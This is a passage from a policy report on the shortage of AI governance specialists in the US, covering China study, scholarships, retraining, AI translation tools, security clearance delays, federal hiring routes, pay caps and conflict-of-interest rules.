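Other counts differ. Camp's *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?* reports that a count made by contacting Chinese universities found 1,104 Americans. Nicholas Burns, a former US ambassador to China, put the 2022 low at around 350, according to USCET's *Event recap*. Open Doors counts only study for academic credit, which probably explains some of the difference. All of these counts show a collapse, and the numbers were already falling before the pandemic.

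The US-China Education Trust (USCET), a nonprofit that promotes educational exchange, consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals about why fewer Americans study in China. Its report, *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), found that most of the Americans still going were undergraduates on short programmes. China refuses visas to some scholars because of their subject, and its universities have become more restrictive. In the United States, some states have passed laws so strict that public universities have cancelled study trips and stopped ordering books from China. Many students also stay away because they fear that time in China would prevent them from getting a security clearance.

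USCET predicts a critical shortage of China expertise within a decade, as today's specialists retire. USCET has an interest in more exchange, and the number of students who go to China is an imperfect guide to the number of future experts, because only a small part of the 11,000 there in 2019 would ever have become specialists. Still, nobody can gain firsthand expertise without going, and a student who didn't go in 2021 can't be an analyst with five years' experience of China in 2026.

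#### Scholarships

Public scholarships used to pay for much of this training. The Boren Awards, run by the National Security Education Program (NSEP), fund long periods of language study abroad for students who intend to work for the US government. In 2026, the programme gave 193 scholarships to undergraduates and 97 fellowships to graduate students, according to the University of Georgia (UGA 2026). Each recipient can get up to $25,000 and must work for the federal government for at least a year afterwards.

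The 290 awards could therefore cost at most $7.25 million, less than 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026. A private donor could easily fund another 290. But the awards cover many languages and careers, and the same multiplication applies to their recipients. If a fifth of them studied Mandarin, a tenth of those had a technical background, and half of those stayed in government after their year of service, the 2026 awards would produce about three people for AI governance. These shares are invented, but the real ones would have to be very high for a general language scholarship to fill AI posts efficiently.

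The awards also no longer take students to mainland China, where they would learn most about the country. USCET reports that Boren, Fulbright and several other government programmes closed during the pandemic and remain suspended or closed for study there. Taiwan has taken some of the students. *Six named Boren awardees for 2026* (Ray, 2026) reports that four scholarship winners from the University of North Georgia will spend a year at National Chengchi University in Taiwan to reach an advanced level of Mandarin. *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (Childs, 2026) reports that Taiwan had a record number of American students in 2024/25. These students may learn the language just as well, but they won't meet mainland officials or see how mainland universities and companies work.

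US universities are also losing federal money for language teaching. In September 2026, the White House moved to cancel $70 million of the $85 million that Congress had approved for international and foreign language education, as Education Week reported in *Trump, Bucking Congress Yet Again, Cancels $100 Million for Education* (2026). Senators from both parties objected, and the Republican chair of the Senate's spending committee called the move illegal. A year earlier, the Education Department had cancelled all the programme's active grants.

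A large foundation could replace $70 million for a year, but most of the money would go to languages and students with no connection to AI. A university that has just lost its grants twice would also hesitate to hire permanent teachers on the basis of one gift.

Demand for language-study places seems to exceed supply. One programme chose about 315 students from more than 4,500 applicants in 2025 (University of Nebraska–Lincoln, 2026). If more scholarships were offered, students would probably take them, at least for courses outside mainland China.

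#### People who already speak Mandarin

Employers can avoid the wait by hiring fluent speakers and teaching them the other skills. Childs reports that 254,458 students from China were at American universities in 2025/26, including 114,043 graduate students. Even if only one graduate student in 1,000 had the right technical background and wanted to work on AI governance, that would be 114 people.

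Many Americans also grew up speaking Mandarin at home, and thousands of people have left careers in diplomacy, journalism or business in China. A think tank could teach one of these people the basics of AI policy much faster than it could teach an AI analyst Mandarin. But citizenship rules exclude Chinese students from many federal jobs, so the small number of Americans with experience of China matters much more there. USCET's director, Rosie Levine, told The PIE News that the government already cannot hire enough of these Americans.

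### Sharing the work and retraining

An employer who can't find one person with all the rare skills a job needs can split them between two people. In the earlier example, the employer would recruit a machine-learning expert with policy experience from a pool of 100 and pair them with a hardware-security engineer who knew nothing about policy. At the $250,000 per person assumed earlier, the two would cost $500,000 a year, which is worth paying if the post would otherwise stay empty.

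Pairing a policy specialist with an engineer works well when the job can be split between them. A team that needs to know whether a seal on a chip would reveal tampering can ask an engineer and wait for the answer. Pairing works less well when the hard part is deciding what to ask. A policy specialist who doesn't know that a particular attack exists won't ask about it, and the engineer may not see that a small technical detail would make an inspection unacceptable to a government. They may need to work together for months before each knows enough to notice what the other has missed. One person with both skills is still very valuable in a live negotiation, where a proposal may need an answer within minutes.

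*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* makes a similar distinction within operations. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, because their work requires little knowledge of AI safety. They find it harder to hire outsiders to manage programmes or recruit researchers, because these jobs involve constant small decisions that depend on knowing the field. A funder considering a paired team could similarly ask how often each person would have to make a decision without consulting the other.

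Retraining lets one person hold all the skills, and the main choice is which expertise that person should start with. According to the review, some of the most valued governance skills are hard to learn from reading, which is why employers often expect experience inside government. A former legislative director with 15 years in Washington could probably learn enough about AI within a year to advise on a bill. An AI researcher would need much longer to learn what the director knows about committees and the people on them. For most advisory jobs, it makes sense to start with someone who has political experience and teach them about AI, even though AI safety organisations find researchers easier to recruit.

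For jobs that rest on deep technical skill, the order is reversed, and technical training comes first. An engineer can learn what a treaty inspector is allowed to do, but a lawyer can't become a hardware-security engineer in a year.

Money helps a good deal here. Suppose a donor pays $150,000 to support each mid-career professional through six months of study and supervised work, and half of the participants stay in AI governance. Each extra person then costs a one-time $300,000, compared with $750,000 a year for the pay rise in the first section's example. Both sets of figures are invented, and a retraining programme would add fewer people than it seemed to if it attracted some who would have moved into the field anyway. It would also need employers willing to hire its graduates, and employers often turn away experienced people who are new to the field.

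The review's author entered the field through a mentored six-month fellowship in the San Francisco Bay Area and could not imagine an outsider learning the same job without something similar. The author had organised effective altruism groups, a background closer to AI safety than most careers, and still found the change hard.

### Translation software and AI expertise

AI systems could make some of this training unnecessary. If an AI system could answer hardware-security questions well enough, an employer could stop requiring that expertise and choose from 100 people instead of five. Similarly, a system that translated Chinese well would let the employer drop the Mandarin requirement.

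Translation software is most useful for public documents. A think tank that follows Chinese AI rules can translate every new draft on the day it appears, which would once have taken several full-time readers. It still needs somebody who knows Chinese, because people who can't read the original can't tell a poor translation from a faithful one of a vague text. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, can mean either "safety" or "security". An agreement on AI safety might cover accidents and loss of control, while one on AI security might cover hacking or threats to the state. A good translation can flag the ambiguity, but the think tank will usually have to ask someone which meaning the drafters intended, or whether they left it vague on purpose.

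Published documents also contain less than they used to. USCET reports that tighter censorship and political pressure affect Chinese universities, news media and official data. Software can translate what is still published but can't recover what was censored.

For other kinds of expertise, the clearest sign that AI is substituting for people comes from employers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites interviews with hiring managers by John Teichman of MATS, who concluded that recent progress in AI was shifting demand towards senior people. This would fit with AI systems taking over tasks that employers used to give to junior staff, while experienced people choose the tasks and check the results. The interviews were mainly about technical research, so the effect on governance may differ. If it is similar, governance teams will need fewer people, but the remaining posts will be harder to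 fill.

How reliable an AI system must be depends on the work. Suppose an assessment involves 20 technical judgements. A system that gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has only a 36 per cent chance of getting all 20 right. At 99.5 per cent accuracy, the chance is 90 per cent. The first system could be very useful for preparing a briefing that an expert will read before anyone acts on it, but it would be dangerous as the only check on whether a country was hiding a large AI training run, because somebody would be looking for a mistake to exploit.

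A human expert can check the AI system's work, and checking often takes less time than doing it. If a hardware-security specialist needed one day a week to check each team's results, one specialist could serve five teams. The five people in the original example could then support 25 teams. Sharing scarce experts this way may be the main benefit of AI tools for these jobs, and it doesn't require perfect tools.

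Funders could cheaply test how well an AI system does a specialist's work by giving it and a human specialist the same past assessments with known flaws. They could then compare what each one missed and how long a second specialist took to find the errors. General test scores are a poor substitute, because an inspector's hardest problems involve incomplete information and people who may be lying. Auditors of AI companies would also have to decide whether to trust a model made by the company they were auditing.

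Rapid AI progress also makes it harder to decide which training to offer or pursue. According to the review, new programmes for AI-security specialists would probably be valuable, but this depends on how cybersecurity work changes in response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. Students choosing a degree face the same uncertainty. A student who expects AI to do most translation by 2030 has less reason to spend 2,200 hours on Mandarin, so the expectation of better tools can reduce the number of experts even before the tools can replace them.

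Political operators would keep much of their value even if AI systems made no technical errors. A legislator's aide may explain in private the real reason a committee chair opposes a bill, but only to someone who has kept confidences before. An AI system can help an adviser prepare for that conversation and suggest what an evasive answer might mean. But it can't draw on a meeting that nobody recorded, and excellent software doesn't give the aide a reason to be frank with a stranger.

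The same is true of work with China. USCET found that many Chinese scholars still want to host Americans, and that personal and institutional relationships are a better guide to what research is possible than assessments made from abroad. Money can pay for flights, conferences and a salary during the years it takes to get to know people. It may be better spent on keeping an experienced specialist, because a successor would have to build most of those relationships from scratch.

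## Security clearances and citizenship requirements

Analysts need a security clearance to work with the US government's classified information on Chinese AI, even if they read Chinese fluently, understand how companies train large models and know people in Beijing. The two clearance levels that matter most for AI governance are Secret and Top Secret.

Most AI governance jobs don't require a security clearance. Legislative advisers and scorecard researchers work mainly from public documents. Embedded assessors see a company's trade secrets, but the company can share those under a contract.

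Some model testing requires a clearance. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which steps defeat most attempts, and governments keep many of those details secret. A tester without access can see that the model repeats textbook material, but can't tell whether its more advanced answers are correct. Intelligence work on foreign AI programmes, such as estimating how many chips a laboratory has, also requires a clearance, as do some verification jobs. An engineer without a clearance can design an inspection device, but can't learn what satellites and intercepted messages already reveal, and so can't judge which inspections would add information.

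*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, covers emergencies such as a hostile group using an AI model to speed up cyberattacks, or a hidden flaw that lets someone disrupt the AI systems running critical infrastructure. LawAI recommends clearing responders to Secret or Top Secret in advance, because nobody can predict which classified information an emergency will involve. It also found that most people with the necessary technical skills work outside government.

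### From sponsor to decision

Nobody can apply for a clearance alone. A sponsor, either a federal agency or a contractor approved for classified work, has to confirm that the person needs access for a particular job. A charity that wants to sponsor its own staff must first get a facility clearance, which approves the organisation itself. This also requires a sponsor, which the charity normally gets by winning a contract that involves classified information. A think tank with $10 million from a donor but no such contract can't start the process for any of its employees.

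The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, travel, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. This usually takes 3 to 10 days, according to officials quoted in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Correcting a faulty form takes another 2 to 5 days.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then carries out the investigation in about 95 per cent of cases. Investigators check records and, for higher clearance levels, interview relatives, friends, neighbours and former colleagues. Some agencies, including the CIA and the FBI, can run their own investigations.

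In the final stage, adjudication, officials weigh the file against government-wide guidelines and decide whether the person is eligible. An eligible person may still see only the information at that level that they need for their job.

Much intelligence on foreign programmes is sensitive compartmented information, which agencies keep in separate, restricted channels. Access requires a further review and approval, and some agencies also ask for a polygraph test. LawAI estimates that getting a Top Secret clearance with this access takes at least six months, and often close to a year or longer.

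### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported the averages that DCSA presented for contractors in 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives government-wide averages for the third quarter of 2025. The council, which oversees vetting, groups cases by risk, with Top Secret clearances in the high-risk group and Secret clearances in the moderate-risk group.

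| Group | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |
| Contractors, Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Whole government, high risk | 12 | 168 | 40 | 220 |
| Whole government, moderate risk | 4 | 68 | 37 | 109 |

For contractors, the decision now takes longer than the investigation. If DCSA halved its investigation time for Top Secret cases, the total would fall only from 243 days to about 195.

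The government-wide totals are lower partly because they cover different people. William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator who writes for ClearanceJobs, points out that they include a very large number of military recruits. Many recruits are young and have few past jobs and addresses to check, which probably explains much of the gap at the moderate level. The two sets of figures also come from different periods. For a nonprofit that works as a contractor, the contractor averages are the better basis for planning.

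Older figures for contractor clearance times aren't comparable with the new ones. In March, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave ranges of 120 to 240 days for Top Secret investigations and 60 to 150 days for most Secret clearances, but those figures left out the slowest tenth of cases. DCSA has since switched to counting every case, so part of any apparent rise comes from the new method. For example, if nine applicants wait 150 days each and the tenth waits 600, the average is 150 days under the old method and 195 under the new one.

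The older figures also contained errors. GAO checked 305 statistics that seven agencies supplied for one quarter of 2024 and found 63 per cent inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 that measured speed, 36 were wrong. The rules required DCSA to exclude the slowest tenth of cases overall, but it also excluded the slowest tenth at each stage, which made the process look faster than it was from 2020 to 2024. The official measure also left out up to 15 days that applicants spent filling in and correcting the questionnaire.

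DCSA corrected its method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards. Czyz (2026) reported in *Personnel Vetting*, GAO's testimony to Congress, that the fastest 90 per cent of new Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. The fastest 90 per cent of high-risk investigations now average 60 days, down from 157, according to the mid-2026 supplement to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. But DCSA's backlog grew from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the middle of the year, so waits may lengthen again.

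In 2026, GAO reported that the intelligence director's office, which oversees the process, still hadn't dealt with the unreliable data. The 243-day figure is good enough for budgeting but a poor guide to any one person's wait. Henderson notes that DCSA doesn't publish the spread of waiting times, so applicants can't see how many cases take far longer than average.

### What the wait costs

Suppose a donor funds a 12-month fellowship in a government office that tests AI models, and the fellow needs a Top Secret clearance. If the process starts on the first day and takes 243 days, the fellow has about four months left for classified work. With a Secret clearance, the fellow would have about five and a half months. If the post also requires compartmented access, the fellowship could end before the clearance arrives.

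If a clearance takes about eight months, a one-year fellowship with a salary of $150,000 leaves about four months of cleared work, at a cost to the donor of $37,500 a month. A two-year fellowship would cost $300,000 and leave about 16 months, or $18,750 for each cleared month. Starting the clearance process before the fellowship begins would reduce the monthly cost even more, if a sponsor agreed to it.

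An employer that pays a new hire $150,000 a year during the 243-day wait spends about $100,000 ($150,000 × 243 ÷ 365). That is up to 20 times the fee a federal agency pays for a first Top Secret clearance, which starts above $5,000, according to LawAI. The salary isn't all wasted if the new hire has other work to do. Someone waiting to test models on classified problems could build the testing software or study published results. If that work is worth half the salary, the wait costs about $50,000.

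Candidates can also wait in their old jobs, which costs the new employer nothing at first. But if each has a 3 per cent chance every month of giving up or taking another offer, more than a fifth will have gone after eight months (1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22), and the employer will have to start again with someone new for each one.

### Who can't apply, and who decides not to

Only US citizens can get a US security clearance, though agencies can sometimes give a foreigner limited access to particular material. The rule matters a great deal in AI because, as LawAI notes, immigrants make up a large share of the country's top AI talent. If only about half of the five suitable people in the earlier machine-learning example were citizens, two or three would remain before any background checks. A donor can pay for an immigration lawyer but can't shorten the five years that a permanent resident usually has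 to wait before applying for citizenship.

#### Recent drug use

LawAI reports that agencies often disqualify applicants who used illegal drugs in the year before applying, including marijuana bought legally under state law. The written guidelines set no fixed period and require officials to judge the whole person. According to LawAI's interviewees, some agencies disregard drug use from several years ago, while others accept almost no past use. A separate law forbids agencies to clear addicts or current users of illegal drugs.

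If an agency wants a year without drugs, an engineer in San Francisco who last used marijuana three months ago has to wait nine months before applying and then, on average, another eight for the clearance. An AI company could hire the same person within weeks. The engineer may also hesitate to describe past drug use on a federal form, and lying on it is a crime. Some suitable people therefore never apply, and processing times don't measure how many.

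LawAI proposes a shorter look-back period on drug use for AI security specialists, or formal waivers for people whose skills an agency urgently needs. Either would help applicants who have used drugs in the past, at almost no cost. But agencies would have to treat AI specialists more leniently than other applicants, and those that see drug use as a sign of poor judgement may refuse.

#### Foreign contacts and time in China

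Applicants with foreign relatives, friends or business partners can still get a clearance, but officials have to consider whether a foreign government could use those people to pressure the applicant or obtain information. Henderson writes that cases with foreign involvement can take much longer than average. Many AI researchers have studied or worked in international groups, so even the citizens among them often have many foreign contacts to explain.

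The same experience can make a China specialist both valuable and hard to clear. Suppose an American studies in Shanghai for a year, works in Beijing for two more, and stays in touch with 15 former colleagues, one of whom later joins a Chinese AI company and another a ministry. A think tank would want to hire the American largely because of those two contacts. A clearance official would have to ask what the two might want in return, and whether the Chinese authorities are watching them. Investigators would also struggle to interview a former landlord or manager in Beijing.

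Suppose another candidate learned Mandarin in Taiwan and has never lived on the mainland. An agency that needs somebody within a year may choose this person simply because the vetting will probably be quicker, even if the first candidate understands Chinese AI policy much better. Students who already avoid China for fear of slower vetting have no good way to judge whether they are right, because published average clearance times don't show how much a year in Shanghai adds.

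Good records can reduce the problem. A student who keeps addresses, travel dates and names of close contacts will find the questionnaire easier to complete ten years later. A scholarship programme could teach this in an afternoon. It could also introduce recipients to people who got a clearance after living in China.

### Ways to shorten the wait

#### Interim clearances

If a first review raises no concerns, an agency can grant an interim clearance while the full investigation continues. LawAI's interviewees said this can save several months, and one reported that the Defense Department had recently begun granting some within days or weeks. A fellow who received an interim clearance after 30 days would have 11 months of a one-year placement left instead of four.

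Agencies differ in how often they grant interim clearances and in what those clearances allow. Some impose so many restrictions that the holder can do little useful work. The people who face the longest waits, such as those with many foreign contacts, are also the least likely to pass the first review without questions.

The Performance Accountability Council's estimate that about 80 per cent of workers start before their vetting is complete is weak evidence about jobs that require a security clearance, because it covers all federal vetting, including for jobs that involve no classified information. Also, only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter.

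#### Moving a clearance between agencies

Agencies must generally accept other agencies' vetting decisions, according to GAO. Within the Department of War (the Defense Department), this takes about two days. Between departments, it can take weeks or months because agencies interpret the standards differently, LawAI found. An expert told LawAI that contractors can have even more trouble than federal employees.

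Poor records cause some of the delay. In a survey reported by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, 22 of 31 agencies named incomplete or low-quality data as the main obstacle to transfers. The government also monitors cleared staff continuously through automated record checks, and an unresolved alert can stop a move to a new contract even if the person is still doing classified work on the old one.

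#### A reserve of cleared experts

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. A federal office would recruit specialists from companies, universities and nonprofits, get them security clearances in advance, and train them together, perhaps twice a year. They would keep their ordinary jobs until an emergency, then work for the government for up to 130 days in a year. That limit would bring them under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules.

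Members of the corps would wait for their clearances before they were needed, when a delay does little harm. Clearing 200 specialists at $5,000 each would cost the government about $1 million, and none of them would need a federal salary while waiting. Training, pay during emergencies and the office's staff would cost much more. Recruitment could also be difficult. LawAI considered the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST as possible homes for the corps, and several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less willing to join if it were under Homeland Security.

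The proposed corps would suit emergencies that last days or weeks. It would do much less for a testing centre that needs the same ten engineers all year, and it wouldn't help people who are ineligible for a clearance. It would also depend on employers releasing important staff during a crisis, when an AI company might need them most. The president could start a corps without new legislation, but LawAI thinks Congress should create it and provide dedicated money.

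### How Britain differs

Britain also requires a sponsor, but it is less strict about citizenship. Applicants usually need to have lived in the UK for at least three years for a Counter-Terrorist Check, five for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, which gives regular access to the most secret material. Officials want this much residence so that they have a history to check, but departments can make exceptions. A Canadian engineer who has lived in London for six years could therefore get a Security Check and work on some classified projects. The intelligence agencies and some other sensitive posts still require British citizenship. Britain's AI Security Institute can draw on a wider group of researchers than an American office whose posts all require clearances, but someone who moved to London last year may have to wait to qualify.

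### What a donor can buy

A donor can easily pay people's salaries while they wait for clearances. $1 million covers eight months for ten people earning $150,000 a year each. This funding is most useful when they have unclassified work to do and a sponsor has already agreed to put them forward. Without a sponsor, the donor is paying them to wait for a process that hasn't begun.

A donor can also pay for the secure room, approved computers and security officer that an organisation needs for classified work, but the government still has to approve the room and provide a contract that needs it. Funding AI work at an organisation that already has approved facilities, such as RAND, would often be quicker than equipping a new think tank. Staff there still need a reason connected to government work to see each piece of classified information.

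Money cannot buy sponsorship for a clearance or a favourable decision. Higher pay may persuade more people to go through vetting, but it doesn't speed up the process. Government spending can, because agencies can pay extra for priority processing and Congress can fund more investigators and adjudicators.

The best use of private money is probably to teach AI to people who already have clearances. ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 contractor staff are enrolled in the government's continuous monitoring. If only one in 1,000 had the technical background and wanted to move into AI governance, that would be 984 people, more than all the non-technical AI safety staff McAleese counted. Six months of training on a $150,000 salary would cost $75,000 per person, less than the cost of waiting for a new Top Secret clearance. Trainees could also keep using their existing clearances, since a contractor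 generally needs a new one only after more than 24 months without access.

Defence contractors already compete hard for people with security clearances, and many of them would need training in both AI and policy. They would also need a new sponsor with a post to fill, so a donor should find an agency willing to take them on before paying for the training.

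## Government rules on hiring, pay and shareholdings

To hire an AI specialist, a federal agency needs legal authority to appoint the person and, usually, its own money for the salary. Suppose an agency offers an engineer $160,000 a year to test AI models, and the engineer won't leave a company job for less than $300,000. A donor could easily cover the $140,000 difference, but for an ordinary federal job it would be a crime for the donor to pay it and for the engineer to accept it.

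### The ban on outside pay

Section 209 of title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids executive branch employees to accept a salary, or any addition to one, for their official work from anyone other than the US government or a state or local government. This rules out payments from individuals, companies and charities. The payer is as guilty as the employee, even if the payer neither seeks nor receives a favour in return.

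The ban is meant to stop officials from depending on outside money. A tester who relies on a foundation for almost half of her income may hesitate to publish a result the foundation dislikes, even if nobody there mentions it. Without the ban, an AI company could pay the people who test its models, and it would be hard to write a law that allowed well-meaning donors but excluded companies. Outside salaries would also let rich people decide which parts of the government grow, which is normally up to Congress.

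Help with living costs can break the law too. In 1978, a private employer wanted to reimburse an employee for temporary housing and travel during a year as a White House Fellow, a placement in a senior government office. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Legal Permissibility of Employer Providing Certain Benefits to Employee* (1978) that both payments would illegally supplement the Fellow's government salary. It also questioned whether the employee could keep receiving discounted telephone service and earning holiday time from the company.

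Thirteen months later, Congress added an exception for the actual cost of relocating to join certain exchange and fellowship programmes. A law or presidential order must have created the programme, so a donor who sets up a new fellowship can't use the exception. Appointments can last no more than a year, plus a short extension.

Other exceptions matter more for AI specialists. New officials can stay in a former employer's pension, health insurance or stock bonus plan. The ban also doesn't cover people who work for the government without pay, or "special government employees", who serve for only part of the year. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed lump sums that Boeing had paid to five employees leaving for government jobs, because they received the money before their federal service began. A payment that depended on staying in the government job could still count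 as illegal pay.

### Lawful routes into an agency

LawAI compared the main ways to bring outside specialists into government quickly:

| Route | Who can use it | Who can pay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | The agency, the lender or both | Closed to for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone with the expertise | The agency, or the usual employer if the person waives federal pay | No work that regular staff already do |
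| Schedule A appointment | Depends on the category, but often anyone | The agency only | Standard federal pay, and sometimes only 30 to 60 days |
| Contractor | Staff of an organisation with a contract | The agency, through the contract | The contract can take a long time to set up |

#### Loans from nonprofits

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act is the clearest lawful way for donors to pay for someone's work in an agency. The donor gives money to a nonprofit, which lends an employee to the agency and keeps paying that person's normal salary. The agency and the nonprofit can split the cost however they like, so the government may pay nothing. The gift generally has to go to the nonprofit because few agencies have legal authority to accept it themselves.

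METR and Redwood Research could probably lend staff this way. Independent researchers can't use the route, and neither can AI companies organised as businesses, even public benefit corporations, which have a social purpose written into their charters. The engineer in the example would have to leave the company, join a nonprofit and work there for at least 90 days before the loan could start. At $300,000 a year, those 90 days would cost the nonprofit about $74,000, though the engineer could do useful work there while both sides prepared the agreement.

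A loan can last two years, with one extension of up to two more. The borrowed employee may lead a project but can't supervise federal staff or write their annual performance reviews. A team can therefore borrow a skilled tester, but not the manager it would need to take on more junior staff.

The lender can end the loan at any time, and it may need its best people back when the agency needs them most. One academic told LawAI that universities are sometimes reluctant to release staff even with plenty of notice. After the loan ends, a tester who returns to a nonprofit generally can't advise it on the matters she handled for the agency, which is a serious drawback if the nonprofit assesses the same companies' models.

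#### Temporary appointments

If Congress has authorised it, an agency can appoint people from AI companies as experts or consultants. They can waive federal pay and keep their usual salaries. Those who take federal pay can earn no more than the top basic rate on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, which was about $163,000 a year in 2025. But experts and consultants can't do the work of regular employees or fill staff shortages. An agency short of model testers could ask them to review its testing methods, but not to fill in as testers.

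Schedule A appointments suit ordinary testing work better. Schedule A is a set of exemptions from competitive hiring, each for a particular kind of job or need. One exemption covers a "critical hiring need" and allows work that overlaps with regular staff's. The agency has to pay the full salary on the federal scale, so a donor can't contribute.

A special government employee is someone an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. This legal status can accompany a temporary appointment. It lifts the ban on outside pay and loosens some conflict-of-interest rules. An ordinary working year has about 260 days, so an agency would need two such people to fill one full-time job.

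The status would suit the reserve the White House ordered in mid-2026. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a presidential memorandum directed the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the civilian workforce, to create a vetted pool of outside AI experts, much like the reserve corps LawAI had proposed.

#### Contractors

Contractors don't have to follow the federal pay scale, so a company with a federal contract can pay its engineers market salaries. The conflict-of-interest rules also apply differently to contractors. LawAI suggests that agencies sign contracts before a crisis and keep experts on retainer. Federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE are probably the easiest places to start, because they already work under federal contracts and employ many people with clearances.

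The agency still has to pay for the contract out of its own budget. If it spends $500,000 on two outside engineers, it has that much less for its own staff.

#### Fellows in Congress

Section 209 covers the executive branch but not Congress. A nonprofit can therefore pay the full salary of a fellow in a congressional office, subject to House or Senate ethics rules. For a donor, this is the simplest way to place an AI specialist in the federal government. A fellow can help write a bill to fund a testing centre, but can't test models at the centre.

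Horizon, which places technology specialists in government, opened an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for federal offices in mid-2026 and said placements would begin "as soon as possible".

### Three to six months, even on the fast routes

Ordinary federal hiring usually involves a public advert and a formal ranking of candidates. Loans, expert appointments and Schedule A avoid most of this, but LawAI found that they still routinely take three to six months. The estimate is best supported for loans, for which the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, gives the same range and says some take up to a year. Schedule A appointments, however, can take only weeks.

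A new nonprofit's first loan of an employee to a government agency is likely to be its slowest. The agency can't certify the nonprofit as eligible until there is a particular person to borrow, and lawyers on both sides then have to agree on terms. Once granted, the certification is permanent and other agencies can rely on it. Donors could pay for the nonprofit's lawyers, or support an early loan mainly to get the nonprofit certified.

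Some of the delay comes from the agencies themselves. Hiring managers often don't know enough about AI to judge candidates quickly, and agencies may compete for the same few people without realising it. LawAI wants Congress to fund specialist recruiters to deal with both problems.

If candidates drop out at the monthly rate assumed earlier for clearances, an agency that takes six months to hire loses about one in six of them, not counting any who drop out while waiting for a clearance.

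### Shares in AI companies

Many AI company employees receive part of their pay in shares. Section 208 of title 18 forbids federal employees from taking part personally and substantially in a matter that would affect their own financial interests. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer count too.

Suppose an engineer leaves Anthropic with 20,000 shares and joins a federal testing team. At the closing price of 23 November 2026, the shares are worth about $1.75 million. If the team finds a serious flaw in a new Claude model, the share price could fall, so the engineer must stay out of that test. Work on standards for all large AI companies could also affect the price. A test of an OpenAI model might be a problem too, since a bad result for a competitor could help Anthropic. The agency's ethics lawyers would have to decide case by case whether the engineer could take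 part.

The engineer could sell the shares, but most holders must wait up to 180 days after Anthropic's flotation. Shares in a company that hasn't floated can be even harder to sell. If the engineer expects Anthropic shares to gain 20 percentage points more in a year than a broad investment fund, selling them means an expected loss of about $350,000. That is more than twice the top basic federal salary, for a posting that may last only a few months. A donor who offered to make up the loss as a reward for government service would probably break section 209.

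An agency can grant a written waiver if it decides the shares are too small to affect the engineer's work, but that is hard to justify for $1.75 million in a company whose models the office tests. Regulations also exempt some small holdings. Without a waiver or exemption, the engineer has to stay out of matters where the shares create a conflict of interest. A large agency might have other work for someone who can't work on Anthropic's models, but a team of five could lose much of what it hired the engineer to do.

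The conflict rules make academics and nonprofit staff easier to appoint, because fewer of them own AI shares. But company engineers often know the newest models best, and those wealthy enough to accept a federal salary are likely to hold the most shares.

### Federal pay and laboratory pay

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000. The institute, an advocacy group, argues that this is a fraction of what even the median AI specialist earns in industry. LawAI reports that the best-paid researchers at leading AI companies earn seven or even eight figures a year, at least four times the federal ceiling. Few governance jobs need people like that, but nonprofits can also pay more than the government. Coefficient Giving advertises salaries of up to $319,500 for grantmakers, almost $70,000 above the ceiling.

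A bigger budget doesn't raise the limit on each salary. With an extra $2 million for salaries, an agency could hire eight more people at $250,000, but it couldn't offer $400,000 to the candidate it most wants. To offer that much, it would need new pay rules or one of the arrangements that let someone else pay.

Some engineers will accept lower pay for a year or two. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". He also said model testers are especially hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. An engineer who moves from $600,000 to $200,000 a year for two years gives up $800,000. Someone with savings might accept the lower salary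 for a fixed term but refuse it for a permanent job.

### Why the US testing centre isn't hiring

The centre Kratsios was discussing is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests AI models for the US government and is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. It was called CAISI until recently, and the AI Safety Institute before that.

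NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, which work on agent security, applied systems, chemical and biological risks, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. None of the six was hiring, according to notices that were still up on 19 November, and NIST gives no reason. The notices may be older than the update, which could have been mainly a change of name, since the text now uses the administration's preferred term "Super Intelligence" throughout.

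A hiring freeze is one possible explanation. The Trump administration imposed one across the government in January 2025, and the federal workforce shrank by 9.9 per cent between September 2024 and January 2026, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*. But Kristen Smith (2026) reported in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that CAISI was looking for AI experts in March 2026, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed federal hiring as one way to join. The 2025 freeze therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a later limit on hiring at the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, could be.

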